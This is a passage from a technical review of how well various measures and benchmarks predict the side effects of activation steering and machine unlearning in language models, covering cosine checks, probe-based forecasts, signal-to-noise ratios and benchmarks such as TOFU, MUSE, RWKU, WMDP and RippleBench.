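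The check also failed to predict refusals, since vectors closer to the refusal direction did not increase them more. The correlations were slightly negative in all three models (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11), and none differed clearly from zero. A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore no evidence that a vector is safe to use.

Vectors that point in very different directions can also have similar effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used seven prompt formats to build vectors for the same behaviours from the same questions. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well.

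### Most side effects follow a few patterns

The side effects have some structure, even though the cosine fails to predict them. One pattern explains about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix for each model. It ranges from answers with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation to short, minimal answers. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92.

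Anyone who steers a model should therefore check whether steering has changed how elaborate its answers are. This check is not enough on its own, because about half of the significant side effects remained mostly intact after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

The size of a side effect depends mainly on the behaviour being measured. Some behaviours respond to almost any steering vector, and others hardly respond at all. The measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in side-effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15 percent.

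### A forecast from unsteered text

Measuring the full matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers per model. Ong and colleagues tried to forecast it with a four-step method that uses only unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them.

1. Collect ordinary answers and have the judge score them on every behaviour. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a layer four or five further on.
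2. For each behaviour B, fit a linear probe, r_B, which estimates the behaviour's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that estimates the later activation from the earlier one. It approximates what the layers in between do to an activation.
4. Multiply the planned steering vector v_A by W to estimate how the push will look at the later layer. Then take its dot product with the probe:

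forecast effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

A positive result means that steering toward A should strengthen B, and a negative one that it should weaken B.

The forecast effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B can differ from that of B on A because each behaviour has both a steering vector v, which produces it, and a probe r, which recognises it. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the layers between the intervention and the probe pass the steering vector along unchanged, so W has no effect. Let v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1), r_A = (0.8, −0.6) and r_B = (0.6, 0.8). The forecast effect of A on B is then v_A · r_B = 0.6, and that of B on A is v_B · r_A = −0.6. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0, so a forecast based on it would be no effect in either direction.

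### How good is the forecast?

Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on one steering vector at a time, making each forecast without that vector's measured side effects. They ranked the side effects from strongest weakening to strongest strengthening and compared the predicted order with the measured order. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
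|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast predicted better than the cosine in all three models but remained far below the limit. If a developer has already measured the side effects of many other vectors on the same model, copying those of the nearest vector gives a better prediction than the forecast. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise well in ordinary text. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

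To test how well the forecast predicts the direction of an effect, Ong and colleagues flagged the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts. The forecast had the right sign in 68, 78 and 71 percent of these cases in the three models, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50 to 58 percent. The cosine had the right sign in 66, 75 and 67 percent of the cases it flagged, and the difference from the forecast was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's clearer advantages are its better ranking and its ability to cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

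The forecast is much less useful for finding the largest side effects. A developer who tested only the flagged tenth would find about a fifth of the largest measured effects. When the forecast did flag a large effect, it had the right sign at least 90 percent of the time. A simple list of the behaviours that usually change most under steering was better at finding large effects, but making that list requires steering the model many times first.

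Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues also steered the models and applied the probes to the actual changes in activations, which removed any error in W. The correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, a noticeable improvement only for the larger Gemma model. A probe that detects a behaviour in ordinary text may not detect it in activations that steering has made unusual.

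The method can also estimate a vector's total side effects from the length of W v_A. Across three models, the rank correlations between this length and the total measured effects were 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Differences in steering strength explained part of this relationship. After adjusting for them, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the lowest, for the smaller Gemma model, was no longer clearly above zero.

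All these results depend on scores from a language model. Scores from a second model, made by another developer, mostly matched them. But when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 important behaviours, the ratings met the agreement target for only four.

### A cost for each direction

Relative dose is the simplest predictor of damage, and Raj found that it tracks the rise in perplexity closely. But it treats a push in every direction as equally harmful. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a measure that gives each direction its own cost. (The first author is not the Nguyen behind *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.)

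Let h be an activation and x the same activation after steering, with h scaled to length 1. Let f be the direction of some other concept, such as politeness. Steering changes the activation's position along f by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change makes increases and decreases count equally:

(fᵀ(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ f fᵀ (x − h)

Averaging over all the other concepts gives the expected damage:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of f fᵀ

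If concepts were spread evenly across all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the damage would be proportional to ‖x − h‖². Because h has length 1, ‖x − h‖² is the square of the relative dose.

Nobody can list every concept in a model, so Nguyen and colleagues replace the average of f fᵀ with the average of h hᵀ over ordinary text. An activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, so this average gives more weight to concepts that appear often or strongly. It also reflects which concepts often occur together. They estimate it from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place where they steer.

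Suppose that activations have two coordinates, with average squares of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the product of the coordinates averages zero. Two pushes of length 0.2 then have very different costs:

- Along the first coordinate, the damage is 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036.
- Along the second coordinate, it is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004.

The first push does nine times as much damage, although both have the same relative dose. The damage can also differ when the two coordinates are equally large on average. If both average squares are 0.5 and the average product is 0.4, the coordinates usually rise and fall together. A push of (0.2, 0.2) then causes damage of 0.072, while a push of (0.2, −0.2) causes damage of 0.008.

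Ordinary steering at a single layer adds αv to the activation, so x − h = αv and the damage is α²vᵀΣv. This value doesn't depend on the prompt, and a developer could calculate it before steering. If the model is steered at many layers, steering at earlier layers changes the activations at later ones, so an exact calculation requires running the steered model.

The matrix Σ records average squares, which reflect a coordinate's mean as well as its variation. A coordinate that is always 0.9 contributes as much as one that alternates between 0.9 and −0.9. Massive activations, which act as constants, could therefore dominate the measure. That may be appropriate, since removing them ruins some models, but in other models the measure might overstate the damage from a harmless change.

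### Does this cost predict lost accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 14B with two methods at many strengths and tested it on short versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. On every benchmark, accuracy fell as their measure rose, with a correlation below −0.9.

This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the experiments varied the steering strength, and stronger steering both raises the predictor and lowers accuracy. Relative steering strength alone might have produced nearly the same correlation, but the paper does not report that comparison. A better test would hold the strength fixed and vary only the direction.

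Nguyen and colleagues' steering method provides an indirect test. It looks for the smallest change to an activation that gives it a chosen cosine with the target direction, using Σ to weight changes in different directions. If all directions had equal weight, the method would rotate the activation straight toward the target. The researchers compared this method with plain rotation on four models while steering the models to comply with harmful requests. Average accuracy differed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points in any model, and plain rotation was slightly better in two of them. Using Σ therefore added little here, although the researchers ran only one step of the search for each activation.

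### Predicting whether steering will work

A steering vector that fails on many prompts is a risk because developers may respond by increasing its strength. Braun and colleagues studied such failures in Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3 percent for the most reliable behaviour to 50 percent for the least.

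One good predictor was directional agreement. Each pair of answers used to build the vector gives a difference between activations, and directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and the final vector. It is 1 when all the differences point the same way. If the differences are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), the vector is their average, (0.6, 0), and the agreement is 0.6. Vectors with higher agreement tended to have larger effects and move fewer cases the wrong way. A later analysis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes that the unreliability comes mainly from variation in the direction of these differences rather than in their length.

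Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this measure and several others on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. The best overall was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² ÷ (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. The ratio is high when these two groups are far apart and each is compact.

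This ratio correlated with the effect of steering at 0.69 to 0.82 in each model, and the correlation remained strong after adjusting for the layer and the set of questions. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction. This suggests that the ratio indicates whether the examples were good enough to find the right vector.

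Part of the correlation may come from dose. As the example with two differences shows, the averaged vector is longer when the differences agree, and neither Braun's team nor Bhattarai and Alhanai scaled their vectors to a common length. Dose is less likely to explain why fewer cases moved the wrong way.

These measures predict whether steering works, but not what damage it causes. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test how steering affects fluency or unrelated tasks, and they warn that a vector with a high ratio could still harm both.

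### Predicting the cost of unlearning

The corresponding measure for unlearning is how much the forget and retain data overlap in the model's activations. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, defined an entanglement score that one can calculate before unlearning begins:

ES = (V_R + V_F) ÷ ½( ‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖² )

V_R and V_F are the variances within the retain and forget sets, μ_R and μ_F are their average activations, and μ is the average over all the data. A high score means the sets are spread out and their averages are close together. If the two sets are the same size, the score is 4 divided by the signal-to-noise ratio between them. The same kind of separation that makes a behaviour easier to steer should therefore make a subject easier to remove.

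Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement scores for several image classifiers, and every unlearning method did worse on the high-scoring sets than on the low-scoring ones. Performance fell most for methods that teach the model wrong labels. Forcing a wrong label on one image probably also changes the model's answers for similar images that it should still recognise. Examples that the model had memorised more strongly were also harder to unlearn with most methods.

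*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark built on fictional authors, reports that when Llama 2 7B unlearned some of these authors, its answers about the remaining fictional authors deteriorated sharply, and more than its answers about real authors did. But such experiments vary the data within one model, so they can't show whether one model is more vulnerable than another.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model instead. They trained six small language models (254 million parameters each) on the same English Wikipedia articles. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During some training steps, biology articles could change only these reserved parts, and the models processed some other articles without using those parts. The share of training steps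 with this procedure ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the six models. The larger the share, the further apart biology and other subjects were in the model's activations.

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the model with ordinary training. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, they lost about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

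This is direct evidence that a difference between models can cause a difference in damage, because the texts and unlearning methods stayed the same. But the training procedure might have changed something besides the overlap. The ranking was also imperfect. With RMU, a model trained with the procedure for only 20 percent of its steps did about as well as the most separated ones. On subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, RMU's damage showed no clear relation to overlap.

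### Do the predictors carry over to other families?

A formula can work in several families even if its fitted numbers do not transfer. The table separates these possibilities.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Models tested | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | Side effects of steering | Gemma, Qwen | Weak, and the best version differed by family |
| Forecast from unsteered text | Direction and order of side effects | Gemma, Qwen | The method did, after refitting on each model |
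| Cost based on Σ | Lost accuracy | Qwen | Untested |
| Agreement and signal-to-noise ratio | Whether steering works | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | The formulas did |
| Overlap of forget and retain data | Damage from unlearning | Image classifiers, one small language-model design | Untested between families |

The evidence is strongest for the directional measures. Braun and colleagues found the link with agreement in Llama 2, and Bhattarai and Alhanai then found it in two other families. Bhattarai and Alhanai also report a correlation of 0.76 for the signal-to-noise ratio across all six models pooled, so its values seem roughly comparable between families. But they did not fit a prediction on some families and test it on another.

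The version of the cosine that best predicts side effects in one model family can predict them poorly in another. In Qwen, the plain cosine was the best version and explained 19 percent of the variation in side effects. In the larger Gemma model, it explained only 1 percent, while a version that discounts the directions in which activations vary most explained 23 percent. To learn which version to use, a developer would have to measure the side effects that the check was supposed to predict.

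Ong and colleagues fitted new probes and a new matrix W for each model. They tried to predict the layers where W would improve on the probes alone, using a rule fitted on two models and tested on the third. The rule worked for the smaller Gemma model but predicted the opposite of the true pattern for Qwen.

In Qwen, strictness of refusal was among the behaviours most closely tied to the main pattern of elaborate versus minimal answers, but the tie was weaker in the Gemma models. So a developer who found that longer answers barely affected refusals in Gemma would have little reason to expect the same in Qwen.

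Even comparing values of the measure based on Σ between families could be difficult. Nguyen and colleagues divide Σ by its largest value in any direction, to put all models on the same scale. If that largest value were 0.9 in one model and 0.05 in another, a direction with an average square of 0.001 in both would score 18 times as high in the second. Families with large massive activations might therefore look safer to steer than they are. To calibrate the measure, researchers would need to steer several families and compare its values with the accuracy each one lost.

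## How well do unlearning benchmarks detect harm to what should be kept?

Unlearning benchmarks usually catch a model that has collapsed, but they often miss narrower damage. They are also poorly suited to comparing model families, because they were designed to compare methods on one or two models. Four widely used benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP, each have one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Only the second set measures side effects, so the benchmark misses any harm those questions don't cover. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found this two-part design in 82 percent of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that they reviewed.

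### Benchmarks that teach a model new material first

TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a model on new material and then have it unlearn part of that material. Researchers can therefore compare the unlearned model with a second copy trained without that part.

The material in *TOFU* is 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, of whom the model must forget 2, 10 or 20. The benchmark measures side effects on three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Each set gets three scores. One is the probability of the correct answer. Another is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order. The last score comes from the truth ratio:

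R = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

All probabilities are adjusted for length. The score is 1 − R, or zero if R is above 1. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results:

model utility = 9 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

A single low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81, but model utility, which is the harmonic mean, is 0.31.

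In 2024, the benchmark's makers tried four unlearning methods on Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model. Utility dropped severely when the forget set covered more than 1 percent of the authors. Some models began to write gibberish after two passes through the forget set. One answer about an author's plans ended in "running running running". Newer methods do better. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that one of them, UNLEARN, kept utility near its original level for all three forget sets.

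Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, set six criteria. Three protect the owner of the data: the model should not repeat the text, recall its facts or reveal that it trained on it. The other three protect the company that runs the model, and only these concern side effects. They all use one score, the average ROUGE between the model's answers and the reference answers to N questions about retained text:

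utility = (1/N) · Σ ROUGE(model's answer, reference answer)

Lee and colleagues measured this score after one removal request, after larger requests, and after four requests in a row. The score tended to fall as the requests grew or accumulated. The table gives results for a single request. The News collection consists of BBC articles. In Books, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them.

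| | News: unwanted facts recalled | News: utility | Books: unwanted facts recalled | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the forget set | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative preference optimisation with a KL penalty | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 66.2 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
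| Who's Harry Potter | 21.2 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The benchmark clearly detected that gradient ascent destroyed the models. The task vector method, which subtracts the weight changes caused by extra training on the forget set, kept utility high mainly because it removed so little of the targeted content. A side-effect score is therefore of little use without the forgetting score.

The measured harm also depends on the baseline model. On Books, the method called Who's Harry Potter reduced utility by 15 percent compared with the model trained without the novels, but by only 5 percent compared with the original model.

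### Benchmarks that use what a model already knows

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as unlearning targets because most models already contain information about them. It also includes 11,379 questions about facts neighbouring these targets, and scores the answers with ROUGE-L. After unlearning Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

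RWKU also tests five general abilities: knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (Big-Bench-Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) and fluency. The table shows scores on most of these for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 runs that each removed knowledge of one person.

| Llama 3 8B | Facts about the person | Neighbouring facts | MMLU | Reasoning | Trivia | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
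| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 42.3 | 53.5 | 706 |
| Steering | 34.8 | 42.6 | 64.8 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 704 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 705 |
| Training on invented facts | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 25.8 | 726 |
| Training to answer "I do not know" | 33.1 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 59.3 | 588 |

The steering vector came from the difference between prompts that cast the model as a novice and as an expert on the person. Steering reduced the model's score on neighbouring facts by over half, its trivia score by two thirds and its reasoning score by more than a third. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point, about as much as under gradient ascent, so testing only MMLU would have made the two methods look equally safe, even though gradient ascent did far less harm.

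WMDP pairs its hazardous questions with three checks: all of MMLU, the four MMLU subjects closest to the hazards (virology, college biology, computer security and college computer science), and MT-Bench for conversation. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first tested a method called CUT, which they later replaced with RMU. CUT's objective is similar to RMU's, but it pushes activations toward a "novice" direction instead of a random one.

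| | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 65.5 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr 7B after LLMU | 59.5 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr 7B after SSD | 55.2 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr 7B after CUT | 29.3 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi 34B, original | 76.3 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi 34B after CUT | 30.9 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

### Multiple-choice scores can hide broken writing

After LLMU, an older unlearning method, Zephyr still scored 20 points above guessing on MMLU but got the lowest possible grade for conversation. SSD, another older method, left it with a lower MMLU score but a much better conversation grade. The two results can differ this much because the MMLU score depends only on which of the four answer letters has the highest probability.

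RWKU's fluency score is also a weak safeguard. It measures how varied the two- and three-word sequences in an answer are, so varied nonsense can still score well.

Measuring perplexity helps reveal damage that forgetting scores miss. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), gradient ascent on a Llama 3.2 model cut recall of RWKU's unwanted facts from 40 to 2 percent but raised perplexity from 13 to 976. Six other established methods kept perplexity near 13 but left recall at 36 percent or more. Forgetting scores alone would have ranked gradient ascent first, despite the damage to the model.

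### An average can hide one ruined subject

According to the WMDP team's figures for RMU, which Thaker and colleagues reproduce, Zephyr's overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. But its accuracy on virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, which is no better than guessing, and on computer security from 65 to 45 percent. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, the drop in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

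Some loss in virology may be unavoidable, since the subject overlaps with the hazardous material. But Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with CUT and concluded that it removed too much, including introductory knowledge. They could see this only because they reported results separately for the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

TOFU's harmonic mean drops sharply if any one of its nine scores is low, but each score is itself an average over many questions. If a model forgot everything about 10 of the 180 authors it should still know, its average on that set would fall by only about 6 percent.

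RWKU's results have a similar weakness because they are averages over 100 runs. If one run in 100 reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, the reported average would fall by only 0.4 points. Averaging also hid the rare edits that ruined a whole model.

### How damage spreads with distance

Retain questions can also be too far from the forgotten topic. World history and algebra reveal little about whether a model that unlearned anthrax still understands vaccines. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the loss at many distances instead of two:

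ripple effect at distance x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x

They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, which gave about 353,000 different questions.

For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses. Rhinoviruses appear at ranks 50 to 100 and herd immunity at 250 to 500. Beyond rank 500, the articles are mostly unrelated, such as lists of films. Crowd workers mostly agreed with this ordering (85 to 97 percent) when comparing a very close article with a distant one, but they could not reliably rank two distant articles.

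Rinberg and colleagues tested eight published methods, including RMU and rerouting, on Llama 3 8B. For nearly all of them, accuracy fell most near the unlearned topics and recovered with distance. Gradient difference and TAR (which trains a model to resist attempts to restore the removed knowledge) caused steep losses that persisted at every distance. Earlier reports had found only minimal losses on MMLU for the same eight methods.

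The result also depends on when training stops. Over eight saved versions of the model, accuracy kept falling with RMU. With ELM, a method that trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy dropped early and then partly recovered.

The models also did much better on the questions nearest to WMDP than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than concepts. But the gap may be partly an artefact, because the correct answer is C in 44 percent of the new questions and A in only 10 percent. A broken model that always picked C would score 44 percent. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias does not affect their before-and-after comparisons, because both models are tested on the same questions. But if unlearning changes which letter a model picks when it cannot answer, the measured loss also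 changes.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

People may ask about material from the forget and retain sets in the same prompt. Thaker and colleagues tested this by joining pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. A model never trained on the first author made up an answer to that question and correctly named the second author.

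Given these prompts, an unlearned model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors declined both questions, although it could answer the second on its own. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot unwanted questions, sometimes answered both and often refused both. Gradient ascent did worse on the ordinary retain questions, but its score barely changed when they came in pairs. The standard benchmark would therefore give a misleading ranking of these methods. The experiments that put a forget-set word in ordinary MMLU questions showed the same weakness in WMDP.

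Shortcuts can also score well when a benchmark cleanly separates the questions to forget from the questions to retain. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refused whenever a forgotten author's full name appeared in the question or answer. It got a perfect or nearly perfect score on TOFU, with no measured side effects, because no retain question mentions those names. The same filter would refuse a librarian's request for a reading list if the list included one of these authors.

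On WMDP, ECO's classifier had learned to recognise the word "college" in the introduction that the testing software adds to many harmless questions. Without that introduction, the classifier did worse than random guessing. ECO's apparent lack of harm to general knowledge therefore depended on how the test presented its questions.

The WMDP paper warns that testing on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used only that benchmark.

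### What the benchmarks' makers have changed

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one software package, and the original TOFU and MUSE pages now direct users to it. Researchers can use it to run MMLU and a fluency test on a model that has unlearned TOFU's fictitious authors, which addresses two gaps in the original benchmark. The package's listed datasets do not include paired questions like those of Thaker and colleagues.

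Dorna and colleagues also tested 12 metrics by training 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B with the unwanted knowledge and 30 without it, then checking whether each metric could distinguish the two groups. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The experiment covered only metrics of forgetting. A matching test of side-effect metrics would need models with known damage, such as some that had lost only virology and others that had lost only fluency.

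### Can any of them compare model families?

| Benchmark | First models tested | Main obstacle to comparing families |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B, Phi-1.5 | The models learn the invented authors to different degrees |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B for News, ICLM 7B for Books | Each model has a different subject to forget |
| RWKU | Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | The questions favour Llama 3 |
| WMDP | Zephyr 7B, Yi 34B | The models differ greatly in size, and only CUT ran on both |
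| RippleBench | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Yi 34B | Only ELM ran on all four |

Researchers could run these tests on more model families, but they often keep to the original models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses TOFU's Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored 0.98 on ROUGE for the invented authors and Phi-1.5 scored 0.87, so Phi-1.5's score had less room to fall.

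RWKU is easier to use on other models because it doesn't require fine-tuning them first. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it directly to LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. But when Jin and colleagues built RWKU, they kept only the questions about famous people that Llama 3 8B could answer, and they built the questions about neighbouring facts in a similar way. Before any unlearning, Llama 3 scored 90.7 on neighbouring facts, compared with 58.3 for Phi-3.

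A model that scores higher before unlearning has more points to lose, which can make it falsely appear more fragile. Gradient ascent lowered Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts by about 12 points and Phi-3's by about 8, but these losses were similar shares of their starting scores, at 13 and 14 percent. Training on invented facts halved Llama 3's trivia score but left Phi-3's unchanged at 15, probably because Phi-3's score was already so low. A fairer test would use only questions that both models answered correctly before unlearning, and compare the models at the same level of forgetting.

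Rinberg and colleagues make the strongest claim about model families. They found nearly identical ripple curves across their models and concluded that the curve depends on the method, not the model. Their evidence covers three families for ELM, since Zephyr is a version of Mistral, but only Llama 3 and Zephyr for RMU.

The conclusion also can't hold for every setting of a method, because adaptive RMU did very different amounts of damage to Mistral when applied at neighbouring layers. Similar curves from two models may only mean that someone had tuned the method well for both.

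## What should be tested when an intervention is moved to a new model?

A developer who moves an intervention to a new model family should retune it, then test free-form writing, mathematics and false refusals as well as knowledge, using far more questions than most studies do. Recent steering benchmarks support most of these steps, but like the unlearning benchmarks, each one misses any harm its questions don't cover.

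### Does steering beat a prompt?

The simplest alternative to steering is to prompt the model for the behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang et al., October 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One scores how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and false refusals. The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on the training examples.

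The overall side-effect score is the average of the eleven changes, each expressed as a share of its measure's range. No activation-steering method in either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer each token, raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.3 points but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12 percent of their range.

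The result hardly depends on weighting the measures equally. In over 99.8 percent of a million random sets of weights, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When the weights heavily favoured a few measures, this was still true in 89 percent of draws for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger.

However, the result comes from only one model family and concerns general concepts rather than safety behaviours. The single-layer methods all acted at layer 20, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model and 48 percent through the larger, so some of them might improve with tuning. A-PSR acts on all layers, so the choice of layer can't explain its side effects.

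The averages are weak evidence about any one vector, because Yang and colleagues steered toward 500 concepts but tested each vector on only 20 MMLU questions at each strength.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) attribute much of prompting's advantage over steering in earlier studies to poor training data for the steering vectors and a poor choice of layer. Two of their steering methods raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 54 percent to 81 and 76 percent. Their main experiments used system prompts that told the model to deceive. A prompting baseline is less useful in that setting because an attacker may already control the prompt.

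### Damage that shows only in free-form text

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas, such as evil, sycophantic and humorous. Another model graded the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence collapsed as the steering grew stronger, and it did so sooner when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. Yet for every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 percent of the original, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

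This may partly be because they added the vector only to the response tokens, and a one-letter answer has very few of them.

Perplexity is a useful warning sign after a bad edit, but it was not a reliable one for steering. The researchers ran the steered text through the unsteered model to measure how unexpected it was. In Llama, perplexity roughly followed the loss of coherence. In Qwen, it rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell faster in one of them. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only modestly, and coherence had already collapsed at weaker steering strengths. The coherence grade also penalises made-up facts, so a low grade for the hallucination persona may partly mean that steering worked.

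Some damage takes several turns to appear. Herbster and colleagues tested steered models in conversations of 5 or 10 turns. Adding the same vector to every token made the model repeat itself more as the conversation went on, both within a reply and across replies. When they steered toward compassion, coherence also declined over the 10 turns. Methods that moved only the activations on the wrong side of a learned boundary caused much less repetition.

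Testing only in English can also miss damage. In Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues found that most methods expressed the target concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but 9 of 13 methods lost more fluency in those languages than in English. With a simple mean-difference vector, the loss grew from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages on a 2-point scale. With prompting, the loss stayed below 0.02.

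### Random directions that disturb the text equally

A behaviour score can move because a vector carries the intended concept or because any large disturbance would move it. Researchers often check this with random vectors of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, an audit method from August 2026, argue that vectors of equal length can disturb a model unequally. For a small push,

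KL ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv

where c is the strength, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and F is a matrix that records how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the steering vector and 1 for a random one, the random vector must be twice as long to change the predictions equally.

Luo and colleagues, like Raj, therefore matched vectors by the KL divergence each caused on unrelated prompts, about 0.1, without looking at the behaviour scores. In Qwen3 14B, a vector against sycophancy then shifted the model's preference toward the intended answer by 4.23 on a log-odds scale.

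| Control vectors (320 of each) | Effect that 5 percent of them exceeded | Number that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole activation space | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, from the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples, with the two answers swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

Vectors from the whole space produced 26 percent of the steering vector's effect on average, so outperforming the unsteered model is weak evidence that a vector carries its concept. The steering vector narrowly failed the strict test against the swapped-answer vectors. A quarter of those vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.8. Because these vectors were so similar to the steering vector, the failure does not show that it lacks a specific effect.

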